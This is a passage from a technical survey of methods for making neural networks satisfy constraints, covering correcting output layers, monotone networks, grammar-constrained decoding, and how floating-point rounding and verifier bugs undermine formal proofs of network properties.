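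Constraints on individual training examples are stronger but still don't guarantee that the model will satisfy them on new inputs. Chamon and Ribeiro trained a small network on the same census data. Without constraints, reversing a person's recorded gender changed the prediction for about 8% of the test set. With a constraint on every training example, it changed the prediction for less than 1%. Deleting gender from the inputs, as Aghaei and colleagues did, would have ensured that reversing it never changed a prediction.

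In one experiment, an image classifier was 93.5% accurate on ordinary test images but misclassified all of them after an attacker made small changes to the pixels. Constraining the loss on attacked images during training made the classifier more robust. The guarantee covers only the distribution of attacks used in training, and a stronger attack can find images outside it. Certified training instead accounts for every permitted change, which prepares the network for a later proof.

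### Rule-breaking in road scenes

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the clearest evidence on penalties. It adds 243 logical rules to a dataset of 22 dashcam videos, in which each road user or traffic light has a box with labels such as "car", "stop" or "junction". One rule forbids labelling a traffic light both red and green. The 41 labels can be combined in about 2.2 trillion ways, and the rules allow just under five million of them.

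Six leading video models of the time, trained without the rules, broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions. The figure reached 99% when a label needed a confidence above 0.9 to count. Some of these violations were probably missing labels rather than contradictory ones. Most predictions broke about two rules, and a model that assigned no labels at all would break exactly two, because two rules require labels to be present. One of them, for example, requires every box to be labelled with at least one type of road user or traffic light. Still, all six models sometimes labelled a light both red and green, and the more accurate models did not break fewer rules.

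Giunchiglia and colleagues then added a penalty based on fuzzy logic, which gives each rule a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In one version, if the model's confidence is $r$ for red and $g$ for green, the degree of truth of "not red or not green" is

$$\min(1,\; (1 - r) + (1 - g)),$$

and the penalty grows as this falls below 1. When both confidences are 0.45, the penalty is zero, yet a model with a threshold of 0.4 reports both colours. The researchers tried three versions of the logic and three penalty weights. Accuracy usually improved a little, but the number of rule-breaking predictions never fell significantly.

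These rates describe models from 2022, and later work still uses such penalties mainly to improve accuracy. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, reduced the memory the penalty needs and gained up to four percentage points in average precision when training on a fifth of the labels. With all the labels, only one of the three versions helped, by about one point. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) applied similar penalties to a larger driving dataset and found the largest gains in predicting locations. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) instead passes the network's predictions to a separate component that searches for labels satisfying the rules, and measures the share of video frames with no violation.

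*Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) describes similar failures in medical models, which sometimes predicted a lower risk for a patient over a longer period than over a shorter one.

In the 2022 study, Giunchiglia and colleagues eliminated the violations by using a solver to correct the network's output labels, which took about a millisecond per prediction. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) builds such corrections into the network as a layer that guarantees compliance for every input.

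## Models that satisfy a constraint by construction

A correcting layer like PiShield's turns whatever the network computes into an output that satisfies the constraint. The rest of the network can stay opaque because the guarantee depends only on this final layer.

Some standard components already enforce simple constraints by construction. A sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so multiplying its output by 100 keeps a credit score between 0 and 100. A softmax turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Other constraints need a specially designed layer, and *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) presents one that much of the later work builds on or competes with.

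### Projection onto a linear limit

Suppose a network divides a budget between two projects, and the shares must satisfy $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$. A raw output of (0.7, 0.6) exceeds the limit by 0.3. The layer replaces it with the nearest allowed point, which is called its projection. For one linear limit $a \cdot y \le b$, the projection is

$$P(y) = y - \frac{a}{\|a\|^2}\,\max(0,\; a \cdot y - b).$$

Here $a = (1, 1)$, $b = 1$ and $\|a\|^2 = 2$, so the layer subtracts 0.15 from each share and returns (0.55, 0.45). It leaves a raw output of (0.2, 0.3) unchanged. Both $a$ and $b$ may depend on the network's input, so the limit can differ from one input to the next.

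The formula has a gradient almost everywhere, so developers can train the network with the layer in place, but the gradient can be zero even when the output is wrong. Suppose the right answer for some example is (0.3, 0.2). The corrected output of (0.55, 0.45) is too high by 0.25 in both shares, but lowering both raw shares by the same small amount changes nothing, because the layer then subtracts less. The example therefore has no effect on the weights. To avoid relying on the layer alone, *DiffSlack* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026) also penalises the raw output for violating the constraint and for its distance from the corrected output.

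Training with the layer can still matter a lot. Zhao and colleagues trained a controller to steer a simulated robot past obstacles to a goal. When they trained with the layer, the robot arrived near the goal without a collision. When they added the layer only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never arrived.

### Several linear limits at once

The nearest point generally has no formula once there are several limits. HardNet gives up the nearest point and uses a different correction. Write the limits as $l(x) \le A(x)\,y \le u(x)$, with one row of $A(x)$ for each, and let $f(x)$ be the raw output. The corrected output is

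$$P(f)(x) = f(x) + A^{+}\big[\max(0,\; l - Af(x)) - \max(0,\; Af(x) - u)\big], \qquad A^{+} = A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $A$ shows why this works. Since $AA^{+}$ is the identity, each constrained quantity outside its range moves to the nearer limit, and the rest stay unchanged. Correcting one violation therefore never causes another. An equality constraint is the special case in which the lower and upper limits are equal.

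The formula requires that, for every input, some output satisfies all the limits and no row of $A(x)$ is a linear combination of the other rows. The second condition means that there can be at most as many rows as outputs. In the budget example, a developer would also want neither share to be negative, but that makes three rows for two outputs. A general pseudoinverse can still replace $A^{+}$, but the corrected output is no longer guaranteed to satisfy the limits. For example, a raw output of (1.4, −0.2) becomes about (1.27, −0.13), which still exceeds the budget and has a negative share.

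Min and Azizan also prove that the layer preserves universal approximation. Large enough networks can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs, and with the layer attached they can still do so for any continuous function that obeys the limits. Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, restate the result with its conditions, which are the two above plus limits that vary continuously with the input. The result holds because the layer leaves a function that obeys the limits unchanged and enlarges small errors by at most a bounded factor, so if a raw network is close to such a function, the corrected network is too. This shows that a good network exists, though training may not find it.

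An exact guarantee covers only the formula that the layer enforces. Bae and colleagues use HardNet's correction to design an observer, a program that estimates a machine's full state from its sensors. The constraint makes the estimates converge according to a learned model of the machine, but any conclusion about the machine itself requires separate assumptions about how accurate that model is.

If a retailer forecasts national sales of 100 and regional sales of 40 and 50, projection onto the requirement that the regions add up to the total gives 96.7, 43.3 and 53.3. The same idea extends to probabilistic forecasts. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) projects the forecast's mean and covariance together, so that every sample from the forecast adds up. This is exact for linear equations and families such as the normal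 distribution. For non-linear equations, the paper's formula for the projected distribution is a first-order approximation.

### CAffNet's trainable layer

Zhao and colleagues designed CAffNet to remove HardNet's condition on the rows. Their layer goes through combinations of limits, treating the limits in each as equations and moving the raw output to a point that solves them. It then discards the points that break any of the original limits and returns the remaining point nearest to the raw output. If the raw output already satisfies every limit, the layer returns it unchanged.

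In the budget example, the layer can project (1.4, −0.2) onto three single limits or three pairs of limits. Each projection onto a single limit gives a point that breaks another limit. The pairs give the corners (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), which are all allowed, and the layer returns (1, 0) because it is the nearest to the original point. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an allowed point exists, at least one combination gives one, and that the universal approximation result carries over.

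The equation $y_1 + y_2 = 1$ has many solutions, and the nearest to the raw output isn't always the best for the task. The layer therefore also includes a second network, trained together with the first, that computes a shift along the line of solutions. For example, it could move (0.55, 0.45) to (0.65, 0.35). However, because the layer selects among separate points, a tiny change in the input can make the output jump.

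In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimisation solver on small problems with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations. Lower objective values are better, and the times are for 1,000 test problems.

| Method | Average objective | Inequalities broken | Equations broken | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT, a conventional solver | −0.349 | 0% | 0% | 25.7 s |
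| Network with a penalty | −0.176 | 0% | 100% | 0.001 s |
| HardNet with a penalty | −0.318 | 1.8% | 99.98% | 0.002 s |
| CAffNet | −0.343 | 0% | 0% | 1.3 s |
| CAffNet, fewer combinations | −0.343 | 0% | 0% | 0.7 s |

HardNet's theorem doesn't cover eight limits on five outputs, so its failures here don't contradict the theorem. The violations were also small, averaging 0.008 for the equations. CAffNet almost matched the solver's objective in a twentieth of the time, but it was several hundred times slower than HardNet. A version built on a transformer also satisfied every limit but had the worst objective, −0.158. In the robot experiment, obeying every limit roughly doubled the objective that the controllers were trained to minimise.

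The computation time goes into checking combinations of limits. This small problem has 11 limits, counting each equation as two inequalities, and 1,023 combinations of up to five. The faster version checks 473. With 50 outputs and 100 limits, even the faster version would have to check about $10^{29}$, so CAffNet suits problems with few outputs or few limits.

### Convex limits and Πnet

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear limits always define convex sets, and so does a limit on the length of a vector, such as the total force on a robot arm. RAYEN, a method that Min and Azizan include in their comparison, enforces convex constraints exactly when the set is the same for every input. It draws a line from a known point inside the set to the raw output, then shortens the line until its end is in the set. With (0, 0) as the inside point, (0.7,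 0.6) becomes about (0.54, 0.46). If the set changed with the input, the method would need a new inside point each time.

Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, handle sets that change with the input by operator splitting, which replaces one hard projection by many easy ones. For linear limits $Cy \le u$, they add a variable $v = Cy$. One set then contains every point that satisfies the equations, including $v = Cy$, and the other contains every point with $v \le u$. Projecting onto the first set takes a matrix multiplication, and projecting onto the second only requires cutting off each number at its limit. Starting from some point $s$, the layer repeats these steps:

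1. Project $s$ onto the first set to get $z$.
2. Reflect $s$ through $z$ to get $2z - s$, pull the part that represents $y$ towards the raw output, and project the result onto the second set to get $t$.
3. Add a multiple of $t - z$ to $s$.

If some point satisfies all the inequalities strictly, $z$ converges to the true projection. The layer stops after a fixed number of rounds and returns $z$, so the inequalities hold only approximately. The equations hold exactly because $z$ comes from the first set.

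Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on 1,024 non-convex problems, each with 1,000 variables, 500 linear equations and 500 linear inequalities. They accepted an answer if it violated no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective was within 5% of the one found by the solver IPOPT. The vast majority of Πnet's answers met both thresholds. Πnet typically took 6 milliseconds to solve one problem, while IPOPT took 10 seconds. For all 1,024 problems, Πnet took 0.28 seconds and IPOPT took about three hours. DC3, an earlier method that reduces violations by gradient steps, was faster than Πnet, but its violations on these problems were too large for its answers to be useful. These times exclude training the networks, so Πnet saves time overall only for someone who has to solve many similar problems.

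*LMI-Net* (2026) applies the same algorithm to conditions on the eigenvalues of a matrix, which control engineers use to prove that a system is stable. Neither method covers non-convex sets. In one demonstration, Grontas and colleagues plan routes for several vehicles at once but leave out collision avoidance, because the space around an obstacle isn't convex.

### Non-linear limits and HardNet++

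Goertzen and colleagues handle non-linear limits by approximating them with linear ones, correcting the output, and repeating. Let $c(y)$ be the constrained quantities, $J$ the matrix of their slopes at the current point $y_k$, and $r(y_k)$ the amounts by which they miss their ranges. Each step is

$$y_{k+1} = y_k - J^\top (JJ^\top + \varepsilon I)^{-1} r(y_k).$$

Without $\varepsilon$, this is HardNet's correction for the linear approximation. That correction moves only parallel to the limits that already hold, so it may never reach a curved feasible set. A positive $\varepsilon$ relaxes this restriction and shortens the steps, which keeps them closer to where the approximation is good.

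One example is the constraint $y_1^2 + y_2^2 \le 1$, which is simple enough to solve directly. If the starting point is (2, 0) and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the first coordinate becomes 1.264, then 1.038, 1.003 and 1.0002. It converges to 1 but never reaches it, so after any fixed number of steps the output still slightly violates the constraint. A developer who knows the size of the remaining error can compensate by setting a slightly stricter constraint.

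Goertzen and colleagues prove that each step shrinks the violation by at least a constant factor if the total violation changes smoothly, its slope is zero only where the violation is as small as possible, and $\varepsilon$ is large enough. The slope condition can fail when the constraint keeps the output outside an obstacle. For example, if the constraint requires $y_1^2 + y_2^2 \ge 1$ and the raw output is exactly (0, 0), the slope is zero in every direction and the layer leaves the output unchanged.

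In their experiment, a simulated robot plans ten steps ahead around an elliptical obstacle, with 50 variables and 80 limits. The slope is zero at the centre of this obstacle too. The theorem also requires $\varepsilon$ to be more than half of a smoothness constant. One of the robot's equations of motion makes that constant at least 1, so $\varepsilon$ must be more than 0.5. The experiment used $\varepsilon = 0.3$, so the theorem doesn't explain its good test results.

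On 100 starting positions, with 500 correction steps each, the plans' objective values were 1.4% higher than IPOPT's on average, compared with 24.8% for a network trained with a penalty. The plans violated the equations of motion by 0.0013 on average and 0.058 at worst, and the obstacle limit by 0.006 at worst. The penalised network's worst violations were 0.209 for the equations of motion and 0.045 for the obstacle limit. DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly, but its objective values were 13.6% higher than IPOPT's, and it violated the obstacle limit by 0.066 at worst.

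DiffSlack turns each inequality $g(y) \le 0$ into an equation $g(y) + s^2 = 0$. The network predicts $s$ along with $y$, which gives the correction steps a better starting point. Wang and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it by planning a car's path through 40 points under 200 non-linear constraints. Over 20,000 test scenes, 93.8% of its paths were free of collisions, at 0.1 seconds per path. A network trained with a penalty for violations reached 72.7% at 0.0002 seconds per path, and the search algorithm Hybrid A* reached 98.8% at 12.3 seconds.

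Every scene had a feasible path, so the remaining 6.2% are failures of DiffSlack itself. The correction converges only from a starting point near the feasible set, and the layer runs for at most 50 steps. The constraints also model the car as three circles, while the collision test used its actual rectangular shape.

Rounding error aside, the guarantees compare as follows.

| Method | Limits covered | What holds when the computation stops |
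|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Linear, no row a combination of the others | All limits, exactly |
| CAffNet | Any linear limits that can be met together | All limits, exactly |
| RAYEN | Convex, the same for every input | All limits, exactly |
| Πnet | Convex | Equations exactly, inequalities to a tolerance |
| HardNet++ | Non-linear | All limits to a tolerance, under regularity conditions |
| DiffSlack | Non-linear inequalities | All limits to a tolerance, from a close enough start |

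### Why an output layer cannot secure the income rule

All of these layers correct one output at a time, but the lender's income rule is relational, so no single score can break it. A layer that corrects each score separately could guarantee the rule only by almost fixing the score for each income in advance. With debt and arrears held constant, the layer has a range of scores it can return at each income. If the network behind the layer is unrestricted, any score in the range for 41,000 can occur together with any score in the range for 42,000. The rule is therefore certain to hold only if every score in the first range is at or below every score in the second. With incomes in whole units from 0 to 200,000 and scores from 0 to 100, the ranges would have an average width of less than 0.0005 points.

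Projection can even destroy monotonicity that a network already has. Suppose that, as income rises, the first raw share in the budget example stays at 0.7 and the second rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so both are non-decreasing. After projection, the first share falls from 0.7 to 0.55 as income rises. To satisfy a relational rule, the network needs a structure that enforces it from input to output.

### Monotone networks and lattices

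Tan's credit models use non-negative weights and non-decreasing units to ensure that the score never falls as income rises. Only the weights on paths from income to the score have to be non-negative, so the weights from debt into the first layer can have any sign. Developers often store each restricted weight as the square of another number so that ordinary training can't make it negative.

With ReLU units, such a network can only bend upwards in income. Adding the mirror-image unit, $\min(0, z)$, fixes this, because it also never decreases but bends downwards. For example, the score $1 + \min(0, i - 1)$, with income $i$ again in units of 100,000, rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and its weights are all positive. The sign condition still excludes some compliant networks.

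A lattice allows an exact condition. It is a table of scores at the corners of a grid, with the values in between filled in by interpolation. If income $i$ and debt $d$ both run from 0 to 1, and $v_{10}$ is the score at high income and low debt, then

$$f(i, d) = (1-i)(1-d)\,v_{00} + i(1-d)\,v_{10} + (1-i)d\,v_{01} + id\,v_{11}.$$

The slope in income is $(1-d)(v_{10} - v_{00}) + d(v_{11} - v_{01})$. It is non-negative at every debt level exactly when $v_{10} \ge v_{00}$ and $v_{11} \ge v_{01}$, so checking the rule takes only two comparisons. A lattice with scores of 60 and 90 at low debt and 20 and 55 at high debt satisfies the rule, since $90 \ge 60$ and $55 \ge 20$.

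The number of corners in a lattice doubles with each added input. With twenty inputs, a lattice has 1,048,576 corners and needs 524,288 comparisons for income alone. Developers therefore add up many small lattices, each on a few inputs. As with tree ensembles, the sum is monotone if every part is monotone, but it can also be monotone when some parts are not.

### A bounded network plus a linear term

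*Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (Kitouni, Nolte and Williams, 2021) describes another way to make a network monotonic, without restricting the signs of its weights. The design limits how fast the network's output can change as its inputs change, then adds a linear term steep enough to outweigh any decrease.

Suppose that the weights leaving each input and each unit have absolute values adding up to at most 1. If income rises by $t$ and nothing else changes, the values in the first layer change by at most $t$ in total. ReLU units cannot enlarge a change, so the same bound holds at every later layer, and the score $g$ changes by at most $t$. The model

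$$f(i, d, a) = \lambda\, g(i, d, a) + \lambda\, i$$

therefore never falls as income rises, because the second term gains $\lambda t$ and the first loses at most $\lambda t$. A function whose rate of change has such a bound is called Lipschitz.

The developer must choose $\lambda$, which caps the slope of $f$ in income at $2\lambda$. A score that climbs 20 points between incomes of 30,000 and 31,000 has a slope of 2,000 per 100,000 of income, so it needs a $\lambda$ of at least 1,000. ReLU units also use up more of the limit on the weights than the slope requires. The function $|z| = \sigma(z) + \sigma(-z)$ has a slope of at most 1, but the absolute values of the two weights leaving $z$ add up to 2. Kitouni and colleagues instead use units that sort their inputs. Feeding $z/2$ and $-z/2$ into such a unit and subtracting the smaller output from the larger gives $|z|$ within the limit.

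The method was developed for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where a program called the trigger selects in real time which collisions to record. Physicists want the model's score to rise with quantities such as the distance a particle travels before it decays, so that the trigger doesn't reject unusually long-lived particles just because the training data contained few of them. Because the method also limits the score's slopes, small changes in the detector can change the score only slightly.

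Kitouni and colleagues report that LHCb adopted the network as its main data-selection algorithm for Run 3, the data-taking period that began in 2022. *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3* (Schulte, Delaney and colleagues, 2023) partly confirms this. It describes these networks as the basis of the trigger that selects decays of particles containing a beauty quark, but presents the work as still in progress. Nolte and Williams co-wrote both papers, so the confirmation isn't independent.

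### Grammar-constrained decoding

Language models produce text one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in the vocabulary and drawing one. Many applications need the text in a strict format such as JSON, a standard notation for structured data. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid.

Grammar-constrained decoding enforces a grammar during generation. At each step, a program finds the tokens that can still lead to a valid string, masks all others by setting their probability to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if the text so far is an opening brace and the grammar requires a quoted field name next, the program masks every token that starts with a digit. It also masks the end-of-text token until the string is complete. A finished string is therefore always valid, whatever the model's weights are, but a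 length limit can cut a string off before it is complete.

The guarantee covers only the form of the output. A grammar can require the field "income" to contain a number, but the number may be wrong. The mask, like an output layer, works on one answer at a time, so it cannot enforce the income rule on a language model that scores applicants.

Masking can also distort the model's probabilities. Suppose the grammar allows only "Approved." and "Refused." as answers to a loan application. Without the mask, the model starts with "Approved" 90% of the time, but in 99% of those cases it continues with "subject to a guarantor". The other 10% of the time, it answers "Refused." The two valid answers have probabilities of 0.9% and 10%, so "Refused." should make up about 92% of valid answers. But the mask doesn't change the first step, because both first words can lead to a valid answer. It then blocks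 "subject to a guarantor", so the model answers "Approved." 90% of the time.

Drawing complete answers until one is valid would give the right proportions, but it would take about nine attempts per answer in this example and far more with a complicated grammar. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead estimate how likely each partial string is to end up valid and adjust the probabilities accordingly. The estimates improve as the program draws more samples.

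In practice, how far the guarantee extends depends on the software. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared six systems on about 10,000 real JSON schemas, which describe the fields a document must contain. The best system supported about twice as many schemas as the worst. Constrained decoding could also make generation about 50% faster, because the program can fill in a token itself when the grammar allows only one, and it improved results on other tasks by up to 4%. Several of the paper's authors develop one of the systems tested.

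Other measurements from 2025 show that the choice of grammar matters. In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues found that a grammar that allows only the final answer can make a model reason worse, because it prevents the model from writing out intermediate steps. Letting the model reason freely and applying the grammar only to the answer raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on tests of mathematics and logic. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues extended masking from the grammar of TypeScript, a programming language, to its type rules, which forbid, for example, passing text to a function that expects a number. This cut compilation errors by more than half and made the programs correct more often. Code that compiles can still compute the wrong thing, however, and only tests or a proof can establish that a given program is correct.

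## From the verified network to the deployed system

A verifier proves a statement about a mathematical function, but a lender or a car maker deploys a program. The program rounds its numbers, and the proof may not account for the rounding. The verifier may have a bug and report a proof where none exists. The specification may also leave out what people care about, in which case even a correct proof is little evidence of safety.

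### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision keeps 24 significant bits, so it can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) but not the next one. Adding 1 to $2^{24}$ gives $2^{24}$ again after rounding. Worked out from left to right, the sum

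$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

is therefore 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision, which keeps 53 bits. The order also matters, since $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ is 1 in both.

Each unit in a network adds up many products, and hardware often splits this sum among parallel processors. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs the computer processes at once, and it can vary between runs. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input.

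In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds always contain the network's exact output, from practical soundness, where the bounds contain every output that the deployed program could produce.

They prove that the first doesn't imply the second, using the simplest case, a sum of fixed numbers. Interval arithmetic that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up always contains the exact sum. But if the computer may add in any order, then for some numbers the interval computed in one order misses the result of another. For example, a verifier that computes $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ in single precision gets an interval containing only 1, while a program that adds the 1 before subtracting returns 0. Neural networks have the same problem because they contain sums, and the more elaborate bounding methods in current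 verifiers don't avoid it.

Interval arithmetic is practically sound if the verifier knows the deployed program's precision, rounding rule and order of addition, and follows them. Otherwise the verifier needs the orders of addition that give the smallest and largest results. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't reliably find these orders, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard.

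They also tested eight verifiers on a handwritten-digit classifier that they had altered to behave differently in different computing environments. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Every verifier missed a version of this kind. Three tests were based on the order of addition. All eight verifiers passed the easiest, four passed the second, apparently by luck, and none passed the hardest. The hardest test is the least realistic, since the hidden behaviour did not appear in any of the eight environments the researchers tried.

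These experiments show what a malicious supplier could hide from a verifier. They don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an honestly trained network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, provides some evidence on this. He studied a program that certifies that no change of size up to $\varepsilon$ alters an image's predicted class. If $m(x)$ is the margin by which the winning class beats another class, and $L$ limits how fast that margin can change, the program checks that

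$$m(x) > L\varepsilon.$$

The program works in exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified it. Murray found false certificates for three normally trained classifiers, but only for $\varepsilon$ between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the standard values, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search around the certified test images found none. He then altered the digit classifier to magnify its rounding errors and found false certificates for 24 of the 9,549 certified images. The alteration barely changed the classifier's accuracy. For a similarly altered classifier of small colour photographs, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. The true numbers may be higher because the search could miss counterexamples.

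Some of the monotone designs described earlier tolerate rounding better than others. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a ReLU network with non-negative weights stays monotone in floating point as long as the computer adds in the same sequence for both applicants. Scoring them in different batches may change that sequence, and then the guarantee no longer holds. The design of Kitouni and colleagues, which adds a linear term to a network with a limited slope, is more sensitive to rounding. Rounding can shift the network's output by an amount that doesn't shrink as two incomes get closer, so the difference in the linear term may be too small to offset it.

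### Proofs that account for rounding

One solution is to deploy the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit such as 1/256. Addition is then exact unless the total grows too large for the format, so the order in which numbers are added doesn't matter. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound verification because its rounding error is bounded. Verification may still be slow, since Alsmann and colleagues' hardness results also cover finite precision.

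Murray instead keeps floating point and adds a term to the check:

$$m(x) > L\varepsilon + \Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ bounds the combined effect of rounding on the margins at $x$ and at any input within $\varepsilon$ of it. Increasing $L$ would not be enough, because the effect of rounding does not shrink to zero as two inputs approach each other. The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false, and it takes milliseconds per input. Certified accuracy fell only slightly except on the colour photographs, where measurements from a higher-precision run recovered most of the loss. The method covers only fully connected networks with simple activation functions such as the ReLU. Murray also proved the theory in a proof assistant, but the certifier is a separate Python program that nobody has verified.

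A third approach protects the verifier's own calculations from rounding errors. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) presents JET, a verifier that rounds its bounds outwards on both ordinary processors and graphics processors. PyRAT, an older verifier, does this only on ordinary processors, because its graphics-processor library offers no control over rounding. In a preliminary test on nine small problems, with the usual quick searches for counterexamples switched off, the graphics-processor version of PyRAT and the leading verifier α,β-CROWN each declared two faulty networks safe. JET gave no wrong answers but solved only the same two problems within the five-minute limit.

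JET's outward rounding ensures that its bounds contain the exact output. A theorem by Szász and colleagues implies that this does not guarantee that the bounds contain the output of a deployed program, which may add numbers in a different order.

### Hidden counterexamples

Verifiers are large programs, some with more than 20,000 lines of code. When a verifier reports a proof that no other verifier can confirm or refute, it is hard to tell whether the proof is correct. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the 2023 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of image-recognition tasks, and no participant found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

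Zhou and colleagues therefore built problems with known answers. For each one, they picked a random input and a second point close to it, then trained a network to misclassify the second point by a small margin and classify everything else nearby correctly. They kept a planted counterexample only if strong automated attacks could not find it. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks. They mixed in problems without planted counterexamples so developers could not assume every rule was false.

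Three of the four verifiers tested reported some of the false rules as proved. In α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the cause was a bug in a shared software library. The library treated an averaging layer's window as always being as wide as the step between windows, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it wasn't. Comparing the two verifiers would not have exposed the bug, because both could make the same mistake. The library's developers have since fixed it. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported proofs for 19 of 20 problems on a transformer-based network, and the cause remains unknown.

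A verifier that passes SoundnessBench may still have bugs, especially in layer types that the benchmark doesn't include. The benchmark is most useful after a developer changes a verifier. VNN-COMP adopted a version of it in 2025 in which every problem has a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

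### Proof certificates

A verifier can support a reported violation with a counterexample, but it normally provides no evidence when it reports that no violation exists. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, have the verifier record its reasoning as a certificate, which a much smaller program then checks.

The certificate follows from how most verifiers work. They split the problem into cases by fixing whether chosen ReLUs are on or off, until they can rule out a violation in every case. In Duong and colleagues' example, a network has four ReLUs, and the rule is that $y_1 > y_2$ for all inputs in a certain range. The certificate lists four cases:

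- ReLU 4 is off.
- ReLU 4 is on and ReLU 2 is off.
- ReLUs 4, 2 and 1 are all on.
- ReLUs 4 and 2 are on and ReLU 1 is off.

These cases cover 8, 4, 2 and 2 of the 16 possible on-off patterns, so no pattern is missing. The checker confirms that the list of cases is complete, then uses a solver to test whether any permitted input in each case could break the rule. If none can, the proof is valid.

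The checker has about 800 lines of code and accepts certificates from different verifiers. This count excludes the commercial solver Gurobi, which does the calculations, and the correctness argument depends on the solver being correct. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against errors.

An earlier type of certificate, from *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), can be checked without a solver. For each case, the verifier supplies multipliers that combine the linear conditions into a contradiction. Suppose a case requires $y \le 2x$, $x \le 1$ and $y \ge 3$. Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives $y \le 2$, which contradicts the third. The checker only multiplies and adds. If rounding errors have made the verifier's proof invalid, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

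Even this simple checker needs scrutiny. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating point, and describes a replacement in Imandra, a language that lets developers prove a program correct. Certificates can also be very long because they reproduce the verifier's whole search, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) addresses how to shorten them. A valid certificate applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so the deployed program could still violate the constraint because of rounding.

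### When a counterexample almost breaks the rule

Rounding also affects counterexamples. Suppose a rule requires an output below 0.5, and the highest output the network can reach is 0.49995. One verifier proves the rule, and another submits the input that gives 0.49995 as its counterexample. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed a small tolerance, so the organisers could in principle have accepted both answers as correct.

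Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter rule for counterexamples in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The submitted input must now lie exactly within the permitted set. The organisers run the network on it with fixed software versions, and the counterexample refutes other teams' proofs only if the output violates the original constraint with no tolerance. This matters for the scores because a wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10. If the output comes within $10^{-4}$ of violating the constraint, the team still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against a verifier that claimed a proof.

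Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The organisers' run also uses floating point, so a counterexample very close to the limit could pass on one computer and fail on another. Keeping the software fixed makes the competition's results reproducible, but it doesn't show whether such a counterexample is valid in exact arithmetic.

### Why nobody can write "no pedestrian is missed" over pixels

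The lender can easily write a formula for the permitted inputs because income, debt and missed payments are meaningful quantities. A high-definition colour image has about 6.2 million numbers, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a pedestrian, because such a formula would already be a perfect pedestrian detector.

Developers instead verify a weaker rule. They take a photograph of a pedestrian and prove that the network still detects the person if each pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$. Even 10,000 such proofs would cover only near-copies of 10,000 photographs. If the pedestrian takes one step, many pixels change by much more than $\varepsilon$, and the proofs no longer apply.

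Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, describe a related difficulty, which they call the embedding gap. People state requirements in metres or other real-world terms, while networks receive rescaled numbers without units. Their example is a car that must stay on a road six metres wide despite a crosswind and a sensor error of up to 0.25 metres. Let $s$ be the current reading of the car's distance from the centre, $s'$ the previous one and $c$ the network's change to the sideways velocity. They prove that the car stays on the road if the wind changes by at most 1 per time step and the network satisfies

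$$|c + 2s - s'| < 1.25$$

whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre. The Vehicle tool translates this condition into the network's own units, in which the range from −3.25 to 3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625, and passes it to a verifier. The translation is possible because the network receives two distances. If it received a camera image, someone would have to state how the image depends on the car's position, and the proof would be only as good as that description.

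### From a controller to the whole system

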